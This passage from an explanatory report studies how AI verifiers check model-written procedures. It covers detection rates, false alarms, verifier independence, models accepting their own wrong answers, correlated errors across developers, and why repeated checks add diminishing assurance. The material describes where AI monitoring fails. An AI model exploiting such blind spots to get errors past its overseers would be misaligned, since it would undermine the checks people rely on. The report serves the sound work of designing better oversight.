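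If GPT-6-luna was tested on only 113 wrong steps, the 95 per cent interval around its recall is about nine percentage points either way. BioPRM's lead of nearly 14 points is probably still real, but its size is uncertain.

Other features of the test may have made the prompted models look worse than they are:

- They had to answer with a single digit and no reasoning or explanation.
- The comparison leaves out Claude Opus 5, which did better than most other models in Li and colleagues' test.
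- The labels mark only the step where the researchers planted the error. A model that flags a later step, spoiled by the same error, gets both a miss and a false alarm. The prompt warned against flagging a valid step merely because another was wrong, but BioPRM could learn this convention from thousands of examples.
- Some of the "sound" protocols may contain natural errors that nobody noticed, so a few of the false alarms may be correct.

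I don't expect these to explain most of the difference in whole-protocol false alarms, because Qwen3.8-flash-next answered the same prompts and rejected only 9.52 per cent of the sound protocols. But it missed half of the faulty ones.

### What false alarms cost a reviewer

About one step in nine is wrong in this test, so a flag is more likely to be correct than it would be in a factory with better drafts. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 hypothetical procedures of twelve steps each, with 1 per cent of the steps (120 of 12,000) wrong. It assumes that each verifier keeps the step-level rates that Shao and colleagues measured, and that a reviewer needs ten minutes to look into each flag.

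| | GPT-6-luna | Qwen3.8-flash-next | BioPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 68 | 61 | 84 |
| Errors missed | 52 | 59 | 36 |
| False alarms | 994 | 316 | 191 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| Reviewer's time | 177 hours | 63 hours | 46 hours |

With GPT-6-luna, the reviewer would check 1,062 flags to find 68 errors, or nearly 16 flags per error. The model's precision in the published test was 41 per cent.

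If false alarms are independent, GPT-6-luna would flag at least one step in 65 per cent of the error-free procedures, compared with 18 per cent for BioPRM. A reviewer who has to open about two in three procedures might do better to read them all, especially as GPT-6-luna left 52 errors unflagged.

Many rejections of whole procedures would also be false alarms. If one procedure in ten contained an error, about 16 per cent of the procedures that GPT-6-luna rejected would be faulty, and about 49 per cent of those that BioPRM rejected. The protocols in the test averaged only 4.4 steps, so the rates for twelve-step procedures could well be different.

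### Models that flag too little or too much

An older benchmark, *BioProBench*, shows how much models differ in their readiness to flag a step as incorrect. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) collected about 27,000 biological protocols and used a language model to plant small errors in them, such as a changed number. In the error-recognition task, a model sees one step, its purpose and the steps immediately before and after it, and decides whether the step is correct. Experts reviewed every question in the test set.

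The ten models tested were right 58 to 65 per cent of the time. About half of the steps were wrong, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Of the steps GPT-4-turbo flagged, 80 per cent were wrong, but it found only 16 per cent of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 66 per cent of the errors but, judging by its scores, also flagged about 41 per cent of the correct steps. These models are now old. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) later reported 68 per cent accuracy for GPT-5 on the same task, only a modest improvement.

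Asking for explicit reasoning did not solve the problem. With a prompt that required structured reasoning, the model QwQ-32b raised its F1 from 59 to 71 per cent and found 89 per cent of the errors. Its precision of 59 per cent implies that it also flagged about six in ten correct steps. F1 can be high despite this many false flags because half of the steps in the test are wrong. At the same rates, in a factory where 1 per cent of steps are wrong, fewer than 2 per cent of the model's flags would be right.

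Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models gave the right reasons for their verdicts. A judge model compared each stated reason with the planted error, and agreed with human experts in 94 per cent of 200 sampled cases. QwQ-32b judged 64 per cent of the steps correctly but scored only 23 per cent for its reasons, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 45 per cent for its reasons. A wrong reason can misdirect the revision. If the verifier flags step 5 of the tank procedure because of the volume, the generator may change the volume and leave the sodium hydroxide at 20 per cent.

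Reference material seems to help, though it's hard to tell how much. When the researchers let a model search their protocol collection, F1 on error recognition rose from 59 to 82 per cent. The test questions came from the same collection, so the search may sometimes have returned the original protocol or one much like it. On 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, an outside benchmark, the same search raised accuracy only from 60 to 64 per cent.

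### Which kinds of error do models miss?

BioPRM's results vary considerably by kind of error. The tank examples in the table are invented. For F1, an error counts as found only if the model flags the right step and names the right kind of error.

| Kind of error | Example from the tank procedure | Errors in training | Errors in the test | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The text says to seal the tank where it should say to drain it | 2,192 | 259 | 84.6% |
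| Object | The first rinse uses solvent instead of water | 3,518 | 312 | 71.9% |
| Parameter | The sodium hydroxide is at 20 per cent instead of 2 | 4,879 | 563 | 66.1% |
| State | The operator dries a tank that still has acid on its walls | 1,090 | 208 | 60.0% |

In a state error, a step relies on a condition that earlier steps have not established. BioPRM correctly found and named only 102 of the 208 state errors, or 49 per cent. Part of the reason may be that only 198 of the 10,586 matched pairs in the second training stage contained a state error. A lack of examples can't explain the result for parameters, which had the most training examples but the second-lowest F1. Recognising a wrong value usually requires knowing the right one, and the protocol may contain no clue to it.

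Li and colleagues' results suggest the same. In their test, models correctly named between 45.0 per cent (MiniMax-M3) and 79.4 per cent (Claude Opus 5) of the wrong values and materials. The range for missing steps was much narrower, from 65.2 to 79.6 per cent. One would expect this if finding a wrong value depends heavily on what a model knows.

Missing steps look easy to find in the LabCompiler test and hard in the BioPRM test, where they would mostly count as state errors. The difference probably comes from the tasks the researchers set. Every protocol in the LabCompiler test contained an error of one of four kinds, and the score measured only whether the model named the right kind. A model that tends to answer "missing step" in unclear cases would score well on missing steps and badly on the other kinds. MiniMax-M3 fits this pattern, with 68.0 per cent on missing steps and 26.6 per cent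 on ambiguous instructions. Its repairs of missing steps scored only 26 points out of 100, so it often seems to have reported a missing step without identifying what was missing. BioPRM had to decide whether a protocol contained any error, which is closer to what a verifier does before a procedure is released.

Conflicts between distant steps are hard even for strong models. Claude Opus 5 correctly named 54.4 per cent of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.4 per cent, although both steps were in the text and no outside knowledge should have been necessary. The other two tests add little on this point because BioPRM accepts at most seven steps and the error-recognition task in BioProBench shows only the neighbouring ones. In the tank procedure, the conflicting values of 150 and 200 litres are only two steps apart, but an 80-step procedure could specify a valve position in step 6 and contradict it in step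 71. A rule check that tracks quantities and valve positions through the text would be a better way to find such conflicts.

### Are planted errors like the ones that generators make?

These scores depend on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones, and some planted errors don't look very natural. In one of BioPRM's examples, a step that should compare DNA sequencing reads with a draft genome instead compares the draft genome with itself. A model that has learned to spot such substitutions may be no better at spotting the mistakes in a fluently written procedure.

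Generators also seem to make different errors from those that researchers plant. When Liu and colleagues asked models to write protocols, the drafts contained a match for fewer than 43 per cent of the steps in the reference protocol, and only 20 to 32 per cent of the drafts' steps matched anything in it. Some of the unmatched steps were probably valid alternatives or different wordings, but the result suggests that the models often left out steps and added irrelevant ones. The planted errors in the same benchmark's error-recognition task only change a reagent, a parameter or an operation within a step, so a verifier could do well on that task without being tested on missing or irrelevant steps.

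*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that models make when writing protocols for laboratory robots. The models often leave out volumes, concentrations or incubation times. They also specify movements that a robot arm can't make, or put a plate into a device that is still closed. An instruction such as "seal the plate" looks complete to a reader, but the robots have to fetch the plate, carry it to the sealer and operate the sealer in the right order. PRISM runs each protocol in a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory, and sends any physical or ordering errors back for correction. The simulation is well suited to catching a closed device because it tracks whether the door is open. Like LabCompiler's device checks, it would miss a wrong concentration that the robot can pipette. The study scored how well models wrote protocols, and its figures don't include a verifier's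 recall.

To get realistic material, *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling, an online platform for laboratory work, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. In 38 of them, the main job is to audit a plan for anything missing, out of order or unsupported. Another model scored the answers against a list of points that a good answer should cover. Across all 149 tasks, Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2 per cent of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent. The best of ten attempts by Claude Opus 5 earned about 75 per cent on average.

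These percentages don't measure recall, because a scientist may have changed a protocol to suit different equipment, and the published version may have been sound. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks, and their results include no false-alarm rate. Still, even with internet access and the highest reasoning settings, the models missed much of what mattered when a real protocol changed. That is some reason to doubt that high scores on single planted errors would carry over to whole procedures.

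Li and colleagues made the only direct comparison between planted and natural errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right kind of error about seven percentage points less often on natural errors from iGEM teams than on planted ones. The gap is only slightly larger than chance would explain, and it may partly reflect a different mix of errors, since the planted set has equal numbers of all four kinds. The modest size of the gap is mildly reassuring, but the iGEM teams were students, and students and language models probably make different mistakes.

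A generator's own errors could be harder for a verifier to find than planted errors of either kind. The generator wrote them as the most plausible continuation of the text, and a verifier with similar training may also rate them as plausible. Tests with planted errors can't measure this effect, since the generator didn't make those errors. To measure it, researchers would have to collect drafts from the generator that a factory or laboratory actually uses, ask experts to mark every error, and count how many the verifier finds.

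## How is a verifier's independence tested?

A verifier is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. "Independence" can mean any of several ways to prevent this, each of which removes a different cause of shared error.

### What independence can mean

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four kinds of independence and adds a limit on what the reviewer sees. In the tank-cleaning example, they would mean that:

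- the verifier works in a fresh conversation, so it has not seen the generator's reasons for choosing 20 per cent sodium hydroxide
- it reviews the draft in a single pass, with no memory of an earlier review in which it accepted step 5
- it does not defer to the generator, as it might if the pipeline gave it the role of the generator's assistant
- it is a different model, usually from another developer
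- it receives restricted information, such as the draft without the request behind it.

A verifier can be independent in some ways but not others. A new conversation with the same model removes the generator's earlier reasoning but not what the model learned in training. If the model learned that 20 per cent is a normal strength, it will probably accept that figure again. Withholding earlier conclusions from the verifier can stop it from simply agreeing with them. In an earlier pilot by Song, reviewers that could see the conclusions of previous stages just confirmed them. But a verifier that isn't given the factory's rules can't notice that the swab test is missing.

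Using a different model seems the most promising of the five, because it changes what the verifier has learned. The change may be smaller than it looks, though, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and refine them with similar methods. An error that many websites repeat can therefore end up in models from rival companies. Some questions also mislead almost any model.

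Models can share errors in numbers as well as in facts. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), researchers asked small models to make rough estimates of quantities. Across four sets of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from two different models. Using a different model therefore helped, but the models still tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Mistakes in the answer key explained only a small part of this overlap. Recalling a concentration or a rinsing time from training is a similar task, so a verifier that relies on its own memory may well share the generator's error.

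### Comparing which errors two reviewers find

One way to test independence is to look at which errors each reviewer finds:

1. Two reviewers separately check the same texts, in which the researchers already know the errors.
2. The researchers sort the errors into those that both reviewers found, those that only one found and those that neither found.
3. They divide the number that both found by the number that at least one found. This is the Jaccard overlap.
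4. They repeat the comparison with two reviews by the same model, because even one model finds different errors from one run to the next.

Song compared ten ways of reviewing AI-written texts, with 90 sessions for each. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. The same model then planted five errors in each text, including a wrong fact, an inconsistency and an omission. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 planted errors by location and keywords.

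The table shows the average results per session, in per cent, for seven of the ten arrangements. It leaves out 39 of their sessions because calls failed or Song could not confirm where the records came from.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, in the conversation that produced the text | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in that conversation | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
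| Claude Opus 4.6, as a sub-agent that also saw the request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh conversation, text only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 23.9 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 29.3 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4, text only | 39.8 | 27.5 | 32.1 |

With no other change, a review in a fresh conversation had an F1 only 1.5 points higher than one in the original conversation, which could easily be chance. A second review in the same conversation did worse, and was the only one of the ten arrangements that differed significantly from a fresh review by Claude. Withholding the request changed the F1 of the three other models by −0.2 to 3.0 points, too little to support a conclusion.

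In the first run, a fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7 per cent), while two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the 14-point difference is 6.7 to 22.0 points.

The two models were still far from independent, although they come from different developers. If their successes had been unrelated, both would have caught about 24 errors (56 × 64 ÷ 150) and both would have missed about 54. In fact, both caught 35 and both missed 65. The misses may be correlated partly because some errors were hard for any reviewer to catch.

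It is also unclear how much of the 14-point gain came from using a different model. GPT-5.4 alone found more errors than Claude alone, so it may have been a stronger reviewer. A fairer comparison, possible on 29 texts, is between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 points has an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could be zero. A pipeline that runs two reviews might do about as well by using the strongest available model for both.

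The overlap figures are also weak evidence that different models notice different things. Two Claude reviews had an average overlap of 52 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37 per cent for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But overlap also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors. If one finds 60 errors and the other finds only 30 of the same ones, the overlap is 50 per cent.

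The tutorials are the texts in Song's study most like procedures, since they tell a reader how to set something up. All six cross-model arrangements scored an F1 of 30 to 42 per cent on the tutorials, while the four same-model arrangements scored 17 to 25 per cent. This is the most encouraging result for cross-model review of procedures, but it comes from ten software tutorials and Song did not test its statistical significance. On code, a fresh Claude review did best.

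A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge, which seemed to cause about 9 per cent of the false alarms from the cross-model reviews. In most of these cases, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. A verifier might similarly object to a detergent released after its training.

There are other reasons for caution. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been formally peer reviewed. Song has only transcribed records of the Claude reviews, not the raw output. The matching program relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so Claude may have received too little credit. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends on which runs are compared, although the mixed pairs did better in every combination (44.7 to 56.7 per cent, against 30.0 to 42.7 for two Claude reviews). When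 Song repeated the comparison on public data from early-2024 models, adding a different model changed recall by only 0.5 points, with an interval that included zero.

The biggest limitation here is that Claude planted these errors on request and may have been able to recognize them as errors. Song's experiment includes no known natural errors, which are harder for same-model review to catch.

### Testing whether a verifier accepts its own errors

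Researchers have long known that models tend to prefer their own output when they judge several answers. For a verifier, what matters is whether this extends to wrong answers. A direct test has four steps:

1. Several models answer the same questions, and the researchers keep only the wrong answers.
2. Every model judges every wrong answer in a fresh conversation, with the same prompt and without the author's name.
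3. The researchers record which answers each model accepts. Since all the answers are wrong, every acceptance is a miss.
4. They estimate how much more readily each model accepts its own wrong answers than those of other models.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) shows why the last step is difficult. Researchers asked three models to check individual steps in mathematical work. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 found errors least reliably in Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may be due to errors that were hard to find rather than favouritism. Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct whichever model had written them.

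*Variation in Verification* (2025) compared 15 generators and 15 verifiers and found that errors by stronger generators were harder to detect. Weaker generators more often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A fair test therefore has to account for both how lenient the verifier is and how hard the generator's errors are to spot.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, did this for six small open models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. The models produced 20,394 wrong answers across five collections of questions. Each of the six then judged all of them, which gave 122,364 verdicts. Jin and colleagues analysed the verdicts with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that separates several influences on an outcome. If *p* is the probability that verifier *i* accepts a wrong answer by generator *j* from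 collection *k*, the model can be written as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *v*ᵢ + *g*ⱼ + *c*ₖ + *s*ᵢ × [*i* = *j*] + *u*.

Here *a* is a constant, *v*ᵢ is the verifier's general leniency, *g*ⱼ is how easily the generator's errors pass, and *c*ₖ is the effect of the collection. The term in square brackets equals 1 when the verifier and generator are the same model and 0 otherwise, so *s*ᵢ measures any extra tendency of a model to accept its own errors. The last term, *u*, stands for random effects, which are included because verdicts on the same question or answer tend to be alike and a question may be unusually hard for a particular verifier.

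The odds of acceptance are *p*/(1 − *p*). A verifier that accepts 50 per cent of wrong answers has odds of 1, and one that accepts 80 per cent has odds of 4. The odds ratio e^*s*ᵢ is the odds that a verifier accepts a wrong answer it wrote itself, divided by the odds that it accepts one written by another model. A ratio of 1 would mean no favouritism. The last column below converts each ratio into the percentage of its own wrong answers the verifier would accept if it accepted half of another model's.

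| Verifier | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Chance of accepting its own error, if 50% for another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 | 90% |

All six models accepted their own errors much more readily than other models' errors. For these models on these questions, same-model review was worse than cross-model review, even when the reviewer started a fresh conversation and wasn't given the author's name.

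The cause is less certain. Jin and colleagues tested whether the models preferred their own answers, right or wrong, using 1,200 answers, half of which were correct. The models also favoured their own correct answers, but the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones (interval 2.2 to 12.0). Most of that average comes from Gemma-4-E4B, where the difference was 26 points. The other five models averaged only about 3 points. A general preference for their own answers may therefore explain a good part of the result.

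The models may also have recognised their own style, since removing a name doesn't remove the wording. But a simpler explanation is that a model judges an answer by working out its own and checking whether they match. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79 per cent of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. In a separate sample of 1,503 wrong answers, a fresh attempt was correct only 8 per cent of the time. The same explanation would account for why a fresh conversation made so little difference in Song's experiment.

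Jin and colleagues got better results by changing the verifier's task. In their method, MirageCheck, the model answers the question afresh and turns any disagreement with the original answer into a neutral question about the image. It then examines the image without seeing either answer, and only afterwards decides which answer the observation supports. For the tank procedure, the equivalent would be to ask what strength the factory's standard specifies, look it up, and then compare it with step 5.

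In the main results, MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers that the models accepted to 40 per cent, from 59 per cent with the best alternative method. Elsewhere the paper gives a smaller reduction of 15 percentage points. But the main results also imply that the models rejected about 38 per cent of correct answers, up from 26 per cent.

These models had roughly four to eight billion parameters and judged short answers about images. A large model that checks a written procedure against documents could behave quite differently. There is some evidence that the problem also occurs with text. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers tended to accept their own wrong solutions and those of models from the same family. Even between families, a verifier accepted more wrong solutions when its own answers resembled the generator's. A verifier with a different name is therefore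 not necessarily independent, and it makes sense to measure how similar two models are before pairing them.

### Counting how often two models make the same mistake

Researchers can measure this similarity without asking either model to review anything:

1. Many models answer the same multiple-choice questions.
2. For each pair of models, the researchers keep the questions that both got wrong.
3. They count how often the two chose the same wrong answer.
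4. They compare this with what chance would produce.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

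Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs agreed most. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. A shared base architecture added another 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the regression implies agreement of about 74 per cent for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation above average accuracy, and 52 per cent for two that are both one standard deviation below. The strongest models, which people would most want as verifiers, are therefore the most likely to share errors.

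Kim and colleagues found that when one model judged others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted the wrong answers they shared. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike two particular models are. Models in general choose some wrong options more often than others, so two models can choose the same one without having anything else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong answer. Their corrected score is 0 if two models give the same wrong answer no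 more often than those estimates predict, and 1 if they do so as often as possible. It averaged only about 0.14.

The corrected score is useful for choosing between two possible verifiers, because it shows which one has more in common with the generator than models usually do. Estimating how many errors will get past a verifier requires the uncorrected score, because the corrected one subtracts the mistakes that nearly every model makes, which no choice of verifier would catch. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

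Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict shared errors from ordinary writing. They measured how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another's, after removing the effect of how often each character appears. The most distant pairs on this measure had an average corrected score of 0.09, and the closest had 0.17. Similarity of meaning predicted almost nothing. The method needs no expert to mark errors, but the relationship between distance and shared errors is fairly weak, and they did not test whether picking distant models improves checking.

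### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore created a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which is

κ = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Here *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike some older measures.

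Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent and would choose the same wrong option on another 0.33 per cent, so the expected agreement, *e*, is 0.813. If they actually agree on 95 per cent, κ is (0.95 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.73. If each model were right only half the time, the same 95 per cent agreement would give a much higher κ.

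Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar nine judge models were to 39 models whose answers they judged. The judges decided whether each answer was correct without seeing the right one. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 per cent of a more accurate Llama model's. Preventing a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

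They also measured 130 models and found that κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and the correlations they found don't establish why models have become more alike.

### Are the latest models any more independent?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs where the preferred response was already known. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (interval 0.42 to 0.68), and the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

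Suppose that two verifiers each give the wrong verdict on 8 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64 per cent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8 per cent, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time.

Choosing a verifier from another developer did not visibly reduce the correlation. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66 per cent of the time, and most of their disagreement with the leading models came from extra mistakes, so a lower correlation can simply reflect a worse verifier.

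Some of the correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, because every good judge will appear to make the same error when a label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the labels hardly affected the result for the small models, but a few bad labels matter more for judges that are wrong on only 8 per cent of cases. A second data set gave a similar correlation, 0.60, for the three models, although their accuracy there was only 71 per cent.

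A choice between two responses, like a verdict on a whole procedure, can be wrong in only one way, but written work can be wrong in many. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models turned descriptions of software into formal specifications, and researchers used logic to check whether two wrong specifications meant the same thing. Two wrong specifications in the same formal language matched 25 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another. Using two different languages lowered these rates to 22 and 6 per cent.

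Two models that write procedures would probably make identical mistakes less often than two models that answer multiple-choice questions. This is only partly reassuring, because a verifier that would not have written the 20 per cent solution itself can still miss the error if it accepts the figure as plausible.

### What a sound test on procedures needs

None of these experiments tested whether a verifier misses errors that occur naturally in model-written procedures. Such a test could combine parts of the designs above.

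A test of independence would need errors that the generators made themselves. Several models would write drafts for the same tasks, and experts would mark the errors in them. Each model would then check all the drafts, including its own. At least three models are needed to estimate separately each one's favouritism towards its own errors. With only two, the results can't distinguish a model that favours its own errors from one whose errors are harder to find.

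The test would also have to hide who wrote each draft. Even with names removed, layout and phrasing can reveal the author. A program could put all the drafts into the same format. Another model could reword them to hide more, but it might correct errors or add new ones, so the experts would have to check the reworded text again.

The verifiers should be about equally capable, because otherwise a stronger verifier will look more independent. Researchers could measure capability on errors that none of the models wrote, such as the natural errors in student protocols that Li and colleagues collected, and choose models with similar recall at the same false-alarm rate. Every verifier should also receive the same documents and instructions. The most useful comparison would be between one review by each of two models and two reviews by either model alone, because a pipeline's designer has to choose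 between these options.

The test also has to measure false alarms, because a verifier that rejects every step would miss none of the generator's errors and would seem perfectly independent.

The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose a model misses 40 per cent of its own errors and 30 per cent of another model's. Researchers would need about 350 errors from each generator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. At 60 errors per 100 procedures, as in the earlier invented example, that means nearly 600 procedures from each generator, and more if errors in the same draft tend to be found or missed together. Experts would have to read all these procedures closely, which may be why researchers have mostly used planted errors and multiple-choice questions.

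## How much do extra checks add when they miss the same errors?

Almost any verifier could be made reliable by running it often enough, if the errors missed by each check were independent of those missed by the others. Suppose a verifier has a 40 per cent chance of missing each error in a set of procedures, whatever earlier checks missed. Two checks would then both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of the errors. Three would all miss 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, and five would all miss about 1 per cent.

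The calculation treats every error as equally hard to see. In the tank procedure, the mismatch between 150 and 200 litres is visible in the text, so a verifier that misses it once may well catch it the next time. But a verifier that doesn't have the factory's rule about the swab test will probably miss that omission every time.

### Letting some errors be harder to see

Suppose that each error has its own probability *p* that a single check misses it. Then *k* checks all miss that error with probability *p*ᵏ, and the share of all errors that survive *k* checks is

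*m*ₖ = the average of *p*ᵏ over all the errors.

If *p* is 0.4 for every error, this gives the same figures as before. If the verifier instead always misses the same two errors in five and always catches the other three, the average miss rate is still 40 per cent, but repeating the check catches no more errors.

A beta distribution covers the cases in between. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and describes how *p* varies from error to error. The number of misses in *k* checks then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial model. The average miss rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation between two checks of the same error is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). To get a miss rate of 40 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, set *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6. The share of errors that survive *k* checks is a product with one factor for each check:

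*m*ₖ = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*a* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1).

To find the share of errors that gets past every check, multiply together the share that each check misses of the errors reaching it. For three checks, this is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224, so 22.4 per cent of the errors get past all three. The fourth and fifth checks miss 85 and 88 per cent of the errors that reach them, which leaves 16.8 per cent after five checks. The share missed rises from 40 per cent at the first check to 88 per cent at the fifth because the earlier checks have already removed most of the easy errors.

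The table compares the percentage of errors that every check misses under this model and with independent checks. In the last column, the verifier can never detect a quarter of the errors, and each check independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing each of the others.

| Number of checks | Independent checks | Beta model, correlation 0.5 | A quarter of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
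| 2 | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 11.2 | 25.0 |

In the beta model, which assumes a correlation of 0.5, five checks leave slightly more errors than two independent checks would. That isn't an extreme assumption, since Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between leading models that chose the better of two responses. But nobody seems to have measured the correlation for verifiers of written procedures.

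### The analysis of verifier cascades

The product formula appears in Han's *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (July 2026). A verifier cascade is a series of checks that releases an answer only if every check accepts it. Han started from Hidayet Aksu's earlier Odds Law, under which each independent check multiplies the odds of a released answer being correct by the same factor. Aksu left open what happens when the checks share errors.

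Han's model gives each wrong answer its own probability of acceptance, and assumes that repeated verdicts on the same answer are otherwise independent. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then

odds of being correct after *k* checks = odds before checking ÷ *m*ₖ.

Suppose that half of the drafts are faulty, so the odds that a draft is sound are 1 to 1 before checking. With the miss rates in the table, three independent checks would raise the odds to about 16 to 1, and 6 per cent of the released drafts would be faulty. With a correlation of 0.5, the odds would reach only about 4.5 to 1, and 18 per cent would be faulty.

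Han proves that whenever *p* varies between errors, each further check adds less evidence than the one before. If *p* follows a beta distribution, the share of errors that all *k* checks miss eventually falls in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ, which is much slower than the exponential fall from independent checks. In the example above, where *b* is 0.6, going from three checks to ten only halves the misses.

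Assuming independence therefore underestimates the error rate by a larger factor as checks are added. In Han's example, half the answers are initially wrong, the verifier accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, the independence formula predicts that 0.2 per cent of released answers will be wrong, while the correlated model predicts 4.7 per cent. After ten checks, the independence formula predicts 0.0006 per cent and the correlated model 1.8 per cent.

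If the verifier can't detect some of the errors, reliability levels off below 100 per cent. Suppose that 50 of 100 drafts are sound and 50 are faulty, and that the verifier can't detect the fault in five of the faulty ones. With unlimited checks, it will eventually reject the other 45. The pipeline then releases 55 drafts, of which 50, or 91 per cent, are sound. More checks of the same kind can't raise that figure. A verifier without the factory's rules, for example, can't detect the missing swab test.

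Extra checks can also do harm, because real verifiers reject some sound work. Han gives an example in which the verifier accepts an average of 67 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, with both rates varying from answer to answer. Half the answers are correct before checking. Among those that pass every check, the correct share is 69 per cent after one check and 79 per cent after five, but it falls to 62 per cent after 20, because the example has fewer correct answers that nearly always pass than wrong answers that do. By then the checks have rejected about 99 per cent of the correct answers, so a factory would have noticed the problem much earlier.

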